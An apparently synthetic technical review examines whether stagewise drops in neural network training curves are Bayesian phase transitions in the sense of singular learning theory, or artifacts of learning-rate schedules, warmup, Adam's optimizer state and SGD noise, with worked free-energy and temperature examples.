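# Learning-rate schedules, warmup and optimizer state as confounds in reading training stages as phase transitions

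## Learning-rate schedules, optimizer state and Bayesian phase transitions

Neural networks tend to learn unevenly. The loss, which measures how badly a network predicts, can barely change for thousands of steps and then fall sharply, and researchers divide training into stages at such points. A stage is an interval of training with a marked change in some measured quantity at either end, whatever the cause of the change. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for a class of models that includes neural networks, suggests one possible cause. It predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this prediction as a guide when they divided the training of a small language model into five stages in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development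 in Transformers*. They rightly described the connection as an analogy.

Neural network training uses a learning-rate schedule and optimizer state, which a Bayesian learner does not have. The schedule changes the step size during the run, and the usual optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients. Either can abruptly change the loss or its curvature while the network still computes much the same function. Distinguishing such a change from a real switch between solutions requires terms from both optimization and Bayesian statistics.

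### Gradient steps and schedules

Training starts from random parameters w (the network's weights and biases, often billions of numbers) and lowers the loss a little at a time. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. Computing it over the whole dataset costs too much, so each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, give, then moves the parameters downhill:

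wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ gₜ

Here gₜ is the minibatch gradient at step t and ηₜ is the learning rate. The minibatch gradient differs from the full gradient by a random error, which halves when the minibatch is four times as large. This minibatch noise persists at a minimum, so under a constant learning rate the parameters keep jittering around it, more widely at larger rates. A common variant adds momentum, where each step follows a velocity that retains a fraction of its previous value. If that fraction is 0.9, a gradient still has 35% of its original weight ten steps later.

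Researchers look for stages in checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals. What they find depends on the learning-rate schedule, the rule that sets ηₜ. Most schedules open with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, and many close with a decay, in which it falls. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) write the main schedules in a single notation in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The warmup ends at step a, the run ends at step T, and the peak rate is η*. During warmup every schedule has ηₜ = η* · t/a. The table gives the rates after warmup, assuming any decay goes to zero, and b is the step at which a late decay begins. The rates are in units of 10⁻⁴ and follow from settings that Yano and colleagues used: a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 1,000 warmup steps out of 80,000, and a late decay from about step 60,000.

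| Schedule | Rule after warmup | Step 40,500 | Step 70,000 | Step 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | η* | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Linear | η* · (T − t)/(T − a) | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Cosine | η* · ½[1 + cos(π(t − a)/(T − a))] | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | η* up to step b, then η* · (T − t)/(T − b) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

After 70,000 steps on the same data, the warmup-stable-decay run is taking steps about thirteen times as large as the cosine run's.

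The cosine schedule comes from Loshchilov and Hutter, who lowered the rate along half a cosine wave and then restarted it at its peak, which often made performance temporarily worse. Language model developers kept a single descent without the restart. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) points out that this schedule requires fixing the length of the run by the time warmup ends. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, proposed warmup-stable-decay, which removes that requirement, and according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) mainstream large projects have since adopted it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main run that holds the rate constant after a 2,000-step warmup. When the team wants a finished model, it forks the run and decays the rate only on the branch, while the main run continues at the constant rate.

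The decay branch can mislead someone trying to identify training stages. Hu and colleagues found, in a model of 36 million parameters, that the loss fell rapidly as soon as the decay began. Decaying over 10% of the training tokens was enough to get the full benefit, but 2.5% was not. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports a similarly dramatic drop over the last 20% of a run. On a plot of the loss alone, such a drop would look very like a phase transition, at exactly the step where the schedule began lowering the learning rate. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) argues that checkpoints from different points of a decay are not directly comparable. Because it needed to read a curve along a single run, it used a constant rate with no warmup or decay, even though this gave a higher final loss.

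The effect appeared earlier in image classifiers. *Super-Convergence* (Smith and Topin, 2017) describes the then-standard practice of holding the learning rate near 0.1 until test accuracy stops improving, cutting it by a factor of ten, and repeating. Under this schedule, accuracy rises and then flattens once at each learning rate, so the curve looks like a staircase. The paper's own one-cycle schedule raises the rate steadily, lowers it again, and then takes it several orders of magnitude below its starting value for the remaining steps. With one-cycle rates of up to 3, a 56-layer network reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, after 10,000 steps. With the standard schedule, it peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000 steps. The two accuracy curves also had quite different shapes, even though the architecture and dataset were the same.

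### Adam and its memory

Most large networks train with Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, or with a close relative. For each parameter Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, both starting at zero:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade. Adam then corrects both averages for their start at zero and takes the step:

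m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ),  v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

In the correction, β₁ᵗ and β₂ᵗ are β₁ and β₂ raised to the power t. Kingma and Ba recommend β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. The schedule enters the update only through ηₜ, which multiplies a base rate in the version set out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), also by Loshchilov and Hutter. The averages m and v are Adam's optimizer state. The factor 1/(√v̂ₜ + ε), which rescales each parameter's step separately, is its preconditioner.

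*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows why the bias correction matters with the example of a constant gradient b. After one step, the raw averages of the gradient and its square are 0.1b and 0.001b², both far too small, and the second reaches 63% of b² only after 1,000 steps. Dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ gives exactly b and b² from the first step on. Without the correction, the first step would be 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times as long as with it. Kingma and Ba found that omitting the correction when β₂ is close to 1 led to very large steps and often to divergence.

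Multiplying every gradient by a hundred hardly changes Adam's steps, because m̂ₜ and √v̂ₜ both grow by the same factor. Each parameter moves by roughly ηₜ at most. On the first step, m̂₁ equals g₁ and √v̂₁ equals |g₁|, so nearly every parameter moves by the full η₁, however small its gradient. With the recommended constants, a parameter whose gradient has been zero for a long time can move by 3.2 times ηₜ when the gradient becomes nonzero. When gradients are tiny, ε reduces the step, so a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ produces half the usual step and one of 10⁻⁹ produces about an eleventh.

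The optimizer's memory of past gradients can change the step size even when the learning rate is constant. For example, a parameter's gradient might stay at 1 for a long time and then suddenly drop to 0.1. The average m adjusts within a few dozen steps, but v still reflects the old, larger gradients. With β₂ = 0.999, the parameter moves by only 0.16 ηₜ per step after a thousand steps and 0.78 ηₜ after five thousand, and eventually returns to ηₜ. Yano and colleagues train with β₂ = 0.95, which shortens the same recovery to about a hundred steps.

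### The posterior and the local learning coefficient

A Bayesian learner takes no steps. It starts from a prior φ(w), a distribution over all settings of the parameters, and reweights every setting by how well it fits the data. The result after n examples is the posterior, which Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, write as

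p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w)

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss over the n examples. (The loss has to be a negative log-likelihood, as the usual cross-entropy is.) With 1,000 examples, a setting whose loss is lower by 0.01 gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. Some versions divide the exponent by a temperature, which flattens the distribution when it is above 1.

In a regular statistical model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the posterior shrinks towards one roughly bell-shaped peak. Neural networks are not regular. If a network computes a · b · x from an input x, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Its minima are degenerate, meaning the parameters can move away from them in some directions with little or no increase in loss. Models with this property are called singular, and their number of parameters is a poor measure of their complexity.

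Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the degeneracy by volume. Around a minimum w*, take all the nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance δ, and call their volume V(δ). As δ shrinks,

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number m is the multiplicity, not Adam's average. When m is 1, as it often is, the logarithm drops out. A lower LLC means that more of the neighbourhood stays within the tolerance as it tightens, so the minimum is more degenerate.

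The exponent can be worked out one direction at a time. If the loss is w², the parameters within tolerance satisfy |w| < δ^(1/2). This interval has length 2δ^(1/2), so the direction contributes 1/2. For w⁴ the interval has length 2δ^(1/4) and the contribution is 1/4. An unused direction, which doesn't affect the loss, keeps its whole interval whatever δ is and contributes 0. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 10, the second by about 3.2, and the third not at all. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate parameters, the contributions add. Hoogland and colleagues give the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, which has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If each of a network's d parameters contributed a quadratic term, the LLC would be d/2.

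The LLC does not measure curvature. Changing the loss from w² to 100w² makes the interval ten times shorter at every tolerance δ, but its length still scales as δ^(1/2), so the LLC stays at 1/2. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), rises from 2 to 200. These statements are about the true LLC, which researchers have to estimate for a real network by running a sampler near a checkpoint and recording how far the loss rises.

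### The free energy formula

How much posterior weight does a whole region of parameter space hold? Add up exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) over the region, take the logarithm and flip the sign, and the result is the region's free energy F. Low free energy means high weight. Watanabe's formula, as Hoogland and colleagues state it, says that for large n

F ≈ n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

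where w* is the lowest point of the region and log is the natural logarithm. The first two terms have a short explanation. A parameter keeps most of its weight if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and loses it exponentially fast beyond that. So the region's total weight is roughly exp(−n Lₙ(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), and that volume scales as n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the product is n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n.

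Loss and degeneracy therefore compete, and the exchange rate between them depends on how much data there is. Suppose region 1 has loss 0.50 and LLC 10, and region 2 has loss 0.49 and LLC 40. Ignoring the lower-order terms, the free energies are 0.50n + 10 log n and 0.49n + 40 log n. They are equal when

0.01 n = 30 log n

which happens at n ≈ 31,000.

| Examples n | Free energy, region 1 | Free energy, region 2 | Region with more weight |
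|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,268 | Region 1 |
| 31,028 | 15,617 | 15,617 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,461 | Region 2 |

Below the critical sample size, most of the posterior mass is in region 1, which fits slightly worse but has far more volume near its minimum. Above it, most of the mass is in region 2. The change is abrupt. Region 1 has about ninety times the weight of region 2 at 500 examples below the critical size, and the ratio is reversed at 500 examples above it. This is a Bayesian phase transition, a switch of posterior mass from one region to another at a critical sample size (or, with the data held fixed, at a critical temperature). It requires a trade-off between loss and LLC. If region 2 had both the lower loss and the lower LLC, it would have more weight at every sample size in this approximation, and there would be no transition.

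The lower-order terms can move the crossing. A constant difference of 10 between the two free energies, from the prior for instance, shifts it by only about 1,100 examples here. With a few hundred examples, such constants matter much more, and the large-n formula may not hold. Chen and colleagues tested a case of that size, using a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and whose solutions arrange the features as regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. (The hexagon constrains two more weights and one more bias, each of which adds 1/2 to the LLC.) They predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600, and when they sampled the posterior directly, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. They advise against reading much into the agreement below about 400 examples.

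These formulas depend only on the model, the prior, the data and, where someone sets one, the temperature. They don't include the learning rate, warmup, or the m and v carried over from earlier gradients, and n counts examples, not training steps. Suppose a network is trained twice on the same 50,000 examples, once with a cosine schedule and once with warmup-stable-decay. The two loss curves may drop at different steps and by different amounts, but both runs have the same posterior. In the two-region example above, that posterior is concentrated in region 2 throughout training.

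The schedule can still affect which region a run ends up in. Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with different SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC, even though most training losses fell to nearly zero. These settings changed where the optimizer went but not the posterior weight of each region.

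## When a training stage counts as a Bayesian phase transition

A researcher reads a stage boundary off a curve, whereas a Bayesian phase transition is a fact about the posterior. To infer one from the other takes four premises:

1. The measured change is larger than noise or smoothing could produce.
2. The measured quantity reflects the solution that the network has reached, and not the momentary condition of the optimizer.
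3. Before and after the change, the parameters lie near distinct regions that differ in loss and LLC.
4. Those two regions exchange posterior mass at some sample size.

### How the inference can fail

Noise and smoothing matter because the transitions a researcher finds in a curve depend on how often they save checkpoints, how many readings they average and how large a drop they count. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used 60 small networks to test whether the change in free energy across a transition predicts how long the transition takes. Lakkapragada counted a transition wherever the smoothed training loss fell by at least 10% of its total fall. The fitted line sloped upwards, but a cruder detection method without smoothing gave a line that sloped downwards, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

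A drop far larger than the noise can also reflect only the optimizer. This may happen when learning-rate decay begins and the parameters jitter less. The drop is measured accurately, but it is weak evidence about the solution.

Even if the solution really has changed, the parameters may have drifted far within one region or reached a copy of the old solution with its neurons relabelled, which has the same loss and LLC. Plateaus near saddle points are harder to classify. At a saddle, the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill, and gradient descent can stay near one for a long time. The free energy formula uses the lowest point of each region, and a saddle is not the lowest point of its own neighbourhood. Comparing two such plateaus therefore requires defining the boundaries of the regions.

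Finally, two distinct regions may never exchange posterior mass. When a network moves to a region with both lower loss and lower LLC, its solution changes, but there is no trade-off between loss and LLC, so there is no Bayesian transition between the two regions, up to lower-order terms.

If the loss falls and the LLC rises, on the other hand, Chen and colleagues show that the formula gives a crossing at

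n / log n = (rise in LLC) / (fall in loss)

when the lower-order terms are equal. Most stage boundaries involve a fall in loss, so the case for a Bayesian counterpart usually comes down to whether the LLC rose. Researchers only have the estimated LLC. If a change in the optimizer's condition pushed that estimate up, it would produce false evidence for a posterior transition.

### The possible verdicts

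| Verdict | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact of measurement | Noise, smoothing or the optimizer's condition explains the change | The loss falls when decay begins, and the network computes much the same function |
| Real change, no Bayesian counterpart | The solution changed, but the old and new regions never exchange posterior mass | The new region has both lower loss and lower LLC |
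| Real change with a Bayesian counterpart | All four premises hold | The new region has lower loss and higher LLC, and overtakes the old one at some sample size |
| Mixed | An optimizer event triggered a real change | A sudden large step throws the parameters into another region, where they stay |

The curves can look alike in all of these cases, so it helps to define each cause by what happens when someone intervenes on it. A schedule-induced transition is a stage boundary that the learning-rate schedule causes, and it moves when the schedule moves. If a drop at step 60,000 comes from the start of decay, delaying the decay to step 70,000 delays the drop by the same amount, and never decaying removes it.

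An optimizer-generated transition can occur even at a constant learning rate, because it comes from the optimizer's step size, memory of past gradients or numerical precision. Changing Adam's β₂, resetting its running averages or increasing the precision may shift or remove the transition, depending on its cause.

A transition in the learned solution is a change in the network's function or internal structure that remains after schedule and optimizer effects are removed. One way to look for it is to briefly train a checkpoint from each side of the boundary at the same low learning rate, with fresh optimizer state, and compare what the two networks compute.

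The timing of a stage boundary is, on its own, weak evidence about whether the stage is a Bayesian phase transition. When gradient steps are small, halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps a real change takes, so the boundary of a real change moves too. Changing the learning-rate schedule, warmup or optimizer state also doesn't change the posterior, because the posterior doesn't depend on them. To show that two regions of parameter space exchange posterior mass, a researcher has to calculate their free energies or sample the posterior.

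### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues did both in their six-feature network, which is small enough that they could also work out its solutions by hand. The network tries to reproduce its input from two hidden dimensions. Each input x has a single nonzero entry, at a random position and with a random size between 0 and 1. The output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes 18 parameters. The loss is the average squared error.

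Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in the plane. Perpendicular arrows don't interfere, and the ReLU removes the interference between opposite arrows. Four arrows pointing to the corners of a square therefore reproduce four features perfectly. The other two features are left out, and each adds 1/18 to the loss.

A pentagon represents a fifth feature but adds some interference. Its arrows have length 1.170 and its biases are −0.282, so when one feature is fully on, its own output is 1.09 and each neighbour's is 0.14. In the hexagon, which represents all six features, each neighbour's output rises to 0.25.

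Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. They also found variants, which brought the total to 18 families. In some, an ignored feature has a positive bias of 1/12. The network then always outputs that feature's average value, which lowers the loss by 1/144. In others, a corner of the square has a bias so negative that its output is always zero. This dead corner leaves many parameters free to vary.

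The hexagon is fixed except for its rotation. The other 17 directions each contribute 1/2 to the LLC, for a total of 8.5.

They located the switch from pentagon to hexagon with a Markov chain sampler, which visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior weight. They ran six chains on each of ten datasets at every sample size, and sorted the samples by their number of corners and positive biases. The predicted critical size, 601 examples, depends on the prior, a standard normal distribution that gives less weight to the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases. Without the prior term, the same equation gives a critical size of about 445.

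They trained the same network with plain minibatch SGD on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, in batches of 20. The learning rate was 0.005, and they describe no warmup, decay or momentum. Each run lasted 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps. The runs started near a square so that high-loss plateaus would be easier to observe, but fewer than ten of the 30 made a transition. A second set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

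The loss settled on plateaus at the values calculated for the polygons and dropped quickly between them. In one run the arrows formed a square with a dead corner, then a complete square, then a pentagon. The estimated LLC rose in steps, at the same transitions where the loss fell.

On this evidence they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that when SGD moves from one plateau to another, there is also a Bayesian transition between the same two regions at some sample size. They added that neither kind of transition has to accompany the other. A Bayesian transition might never occur in training, for instance, if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

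Their free energy calculations suggested a Bayesian antecedent for every transition they saw in SGD except two. Both exceptions were between very degenerate squares, where any free energy crossing would occur at so few examples that the calculations could not confirm it exists.

### How far the result goes

The table compares three switches. The first and last critical sizes are from the paper, and the middle one is calculated from the paper's values using the same equation.

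| Switch | Fall in loss | Rise in LLC | Critical sample size | Seen in SGD? | Seen by sampling the posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one positive bias to pentagon | 0.035 | 2 (partly estimated) | About 380 | Yes | Unclear, since classification is unreliable below 400 |
| Pentagon to pentagon with one positive bias | 0.007 | 1.5 | About 1,600 | Yes | No, since the reported range ends near 1,000 |
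| Pentagon to hexagon | 0.021 | 1.5 | 601 | No | Yes |

Sampling clearly confirmed only one switch, which never occurred in SGD training. The claim that the switches seen in SGD training have Bayesian counterparts depends on the free energy formula.

Every SGD run used the same 1,000 examples throughout, so the posterior did not change during training. At that sample size, most of its mass was already at the hexagon. In the middle row, SGD moved from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a positive bias because the second has lower loss, even though the formula gives the plain pentagon about thirty times the posterior weight at n = 1,000. A particular dataset could shift that figure. So an antecedent, in the sense of the hypothesis, is a crossing that exists at some sample size, even if no one trained the network at that size.

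The evidence that SGD visits distinct regions is much stronger. The plateaus match losses that the theory gives exactly, and the arrows visibly rearrange, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The LLC curve is less precise, because each plotted value averages readings spread over about 150 passes through the data, and the estimator returned negative numbers for the most degenerate squares, although a true LLC cannot be negative. The estimator still ranked the solutions in the expected order.

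The experiment used a constant learning rate and no running averages, so neither a schedule nor Adam's memory can have caused these drops. It did not test whether warmup, decay or Adam would change the curves. It also used only one learning rate, so it cannot show whether step size affects which transitions occur. Larger steps might carry a run from the pentagon to the hexagon. That would be a mixed case, because the change would be real and have a Bayesian counterpart near n = 600, but the optimizer would have determined its timing.

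### Later tests of the hypothesis

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a grid, where the cheese was often in the top-left corner. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and eventually it went straight to the cheese. Its regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour, fell sharply between these stages. The average estimated LLC over 25 runs was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

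This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the earlier one. First, the mouse gathers new experience at every step, so the sample size grows during training and could pass a critical value. Second, Elliott and colleagues defined the stages by how the mouse behaves. A smaller learning rate might make the loss drop without changing the solution, but it would not by itself send the mouse towards the cheese. Moderate changes to the threshold for assigning a stage moved the boundaries only slightly.

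They did not sample the posterior, however, so they only infer the exchange of mass from falling regret and rising LLC. They also note that a different prior can delay or eliminate a Bayesian transition. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) study language-model-style networks in which a general solution appears early and later gives way to a specialized one. They give a similar explanation for this change, also backed by LLC estimates.

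Grokking fits the hypothesis less well. A network that groks fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data climbed, while training accuracy stayed flat. The improvement was real, but the LLC fell during it, whereas under the usual trade-off it would rise.

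If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower LLC has more weight at every sample size, unless the lower-order terms are large enough to outweigh the difference in LLC. With an LLC gap of 100, for example, those terms would have to favor the memorizing solution by 700 in free energy for it to have more weight until about 1,100 examples.

The order of the two LLCs is less certain than the estimates suggest. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, the paper's formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and a generic value of 80,896 for the generalizing one. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first treats half the network as frozen and the second drops if the solution uses fewer distinct units. But the formulas don't show that the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, so that claim depends on the estimates.

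Cullen and colleagues are sensible not to treat training time as sample size. They use the LLC to compare the posterior weight of different regions, and treat the timing of SGD's moves between them as a matter of training dynamics. No general result links posterior weight to when SGD moves. As *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out, the parameters SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable under the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) likewise says there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to favour singular solutions, though it notes growing evidence that SGD does.

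Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* (2025) comes closest to connecting SGD with the Bayesian posterior. It models SGD late in training as a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the degeneracy of the loss determines how freely the particle can move. They find that within a region, SGD settles into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which parameters it can reach. The derivation assumes large batches and an LLC that is roughly constant across the region, and they expect the LLC condition to hold away from phase transitions. The result describes how SGD spreads out within a region, but not when it will leave for another.

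## Lower learning rate and lower temperature

Loss usually falls when the learning rate is lowered, much as a physical system loses energy when it cools. For a simple loss, SGD at a fixed learning rate jitters around the minimum about as widely as samples from a Bayesian posterior at a temperature set by the learning rate. But lowering the temperature can also move the posterior to a different region of parameter space. A drop in loss during learning-rate decay could therefore come from less jitter around the same solution or from a move to a new one.

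### The loss that noisy steps add

Take a single parameter w with loss ½aw², so the minimum is at zero and the curvature is a. Each minibatch gradient is the true gradient aw plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ². One SGD step gives

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa) wₜ − η · error

The first term pulls w towards the minimum and the second adds fresh noise with variance η²σ². After many steps the two effects balance, and the variance s² of w stops changing:

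s² = (1 − ηa)² s² + η²σ²

The solution is s² = ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)), which is about ησ²/(2a) when ηa is much smaller than 2. The average loss above the minimum is ½as², so

excess loss ≈ ησ²/4

The curvature cancels out of the excess loss because a steeper direction keeps the parameter closer to the minimum, but the same displacement raises the loss more there. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) derives this result and compares it to the equipartition theorem in physics, under which every vibrating part of a warm object has the same average energy however stiff its spring. The approximation fails in very steep directions. At ηa = 1 the excess is twice what the formula gives, and it grows without limit as ηa approaches 2.

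If the noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction and no correlation between directions, each quadratic direction adds ησ²/4 to the loss. With σ² = 0.01 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, a thousand directions add 0.25. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 reduces this to 0.025, although the minimum hasn't moved.

Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used 2,000 warmup steps, 7,000 steps at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, and a 1,000-step decay to a final rate that differed between runs. Except at the lowest final rates, the validation loss followed a straight line:

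final loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate

Ending at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁴ therefore lowers the loss by 0.033. This difference comes from the jitter, assuming that the runs made nearly the same lasting progress during the short decay.

### The matching posterior

A tempered posterior has an extra constant β, the inverse temperature, which has nothing to do with Adam's β₁ and β₂:

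p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w)) φ(w)

The ordinary posterior has β = 1. Since n and β appear only as a product, we can combine them into a single temperature, τ = 1/(nβ). The ordinary posterior for 10,000 examples then has a temperature of 0.0001.

How far above the minimum does a typical posterior sample lie? Near a minimum with LLC λ, the volume of parameters with excess loss below δ grows as δ^λ, leaving aside the logarithm that appears when the multiplicity is above 1. The volume at an excess of about δ is then proportional to δ^(λ−1), and the posterior weights it by exp(−δ/τ). If the temperature is low enough to keep samples near the minimum, the average excess is

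∫ δ · δ^(λ−1) exp(−δ/τ) dδ / ∫ δ^(λ−1) exp(−δ/τ) dδ = λτ = λ/(nβ)

A quadratic direction has an LLC of 1/2, so it adds τ/2. SGD adds ησ²/4 in the same direction. The two are equal when

τ = ησ²/2

This is SGD's effective temperature. Halving the learning rate halves it, and so does doubling the batch size, because that halves the noise variance.

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) derive the same dependence by treating SGD as a continuous process. They show that SGD would sample from a tempered posterior if its noise were isotropic and equally strong everywhere. Momentum also divides the temperature by one minus the fraction of velocity retained, so a fraction of 0.9 makes the temperature ten times as high.

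In tests on a small network that classified handwritten digits, the batch size that gave the best accuracy on new images rose in proportion to the learning rate over a hundredfold range. This supports the idea that the ratio of learning rate to batch size controls the noise, but it doesn't show that the network was sampling from a posterior.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derive the constant learning rate at which SGD's spread best matches the ordinary posterior. For isotropic noise, this rate reduces to η = 2/(nσ²), which makes ησ²/2 equal to 1/n. With 50,000 examples and σ² = 0.01, it is 0.004. At a rate of 0.1, SGD spreads as widely as a posterior for only 2,000 examples, and after a decay to 0.01, it spreads as widely as one for 20,000. In a linear regression on wine quality data, the measured spread agreed closely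 with their prediction.

### Cooling within a region and past a critical temperature

The two regions from the earlier free energy example show what cooling can do. Region 1 has a minimum loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and region 2 has a minimum loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 40. The table gives the average loss in each region, which is its minimum loss plus its LLC times the temperature. It also shows which region has more posterior weight, ignoring the lower-order terms as before.

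| Temperature | nβ | Average loss, region 1 | Average loss, region 2 | Region with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.5100 | 0.5300 | Region 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.5010 | 0.4940 | Region 1 |
| 0.0000322 | 31,028 | 0.5003 | 0.4913 | Equal |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.5001 | 0.4904 | Region 2 |

Lowering the temperature from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces the average loss in region 1 by 0.009, almost the whole 0.01 gap between the two minima. But no transition takes place, because region 1 has more weight throughout. The loss falls smoothly, in proportion to the temperature, as the parameters stay closer to the same minimum.

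At a temperature of 0.0000322, the posterior switches to region 2 and the average loss falls from 0.5003 to 0.4913. This drop is also 0.009, so someone who knew only its size couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The second drop is a Bayesian phase transition. Raising β tenfold on a fixed dataset has the same effect on the free energy formula as collecting ten times as many examples with the same average loss, so a critical temperature corresponds to a critical sample size. The switch is also much sharper than the cooling within region 1, with nearly all of the weight changing region during a 3% fall in temperature around the critical value.

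SGD may not make this switch when its learning rate decays, because it has to travel between the regions, whereas the posterior's mass can be in either. Mandt and colleagues point out that the time a noisy process takes to escape from a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height h of the barrier. The main factor in that time is roughly exp(h/τ), where τ is the temperature. For a barrier of 0.005, this factor is about 150 at a temperature of 0.001 and about 5 × 10²¹ at 0.0001.

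Decay can therefore make region 2 preferable in the posterior while leaving SGD almost no chance of reaching it. Unless a downhill path or a very low barrier connects the regions, a run that cools below the critical temperature will probably stay in region 1, just as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. The run's loss would then drop entirely because of cooling within region 1.

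High temperatures can also hide a real change. At a temperature of 0.001, the average loss is 0.02 higher in region 2 than in region 1, even though region 2 has the lower minimum. The loss would therefore rise in a run that moved from region 1 to region 2 at that temperature, and the benefit would appear only after the learning rate fell. The two averages cross at a temperature of about 0.00033, well above the critical temperature, so the region with the lower average loss at a given learning rate may not be the one with the higher posterior probability.

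### Where the likeness ends

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) studies a linear model that learns from noisy labels. The label noise produces gradient noise whose variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature there, so a direction with a curvature of 100 has a hundred times the temperature of a direction with a curvature of 1.

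With this noise, SGD spreads the parameters equally widely in the steep and flat directions, because the extra noise in the steep direction exactly offsets the stronger pull towards the minimum. A posterior would be ten times narrower in the steep direction than in the flat one, so no single temperature describes the distribution SGD produces.

This objection doesn't apply to the drop in loss. Mandt and colleagues give an equation for the spread of SGD under any constant noise near a quadratic minimum. It implies that the total excess loss is η/4 times the sum of the noise variances over all directions, whatever the shape of the noise. Halving the learning rate therefore still halves the excess loss once the jitter has settled. Calculating the drop requires weaker assumptions than claiming that SGD samples from a posterior.

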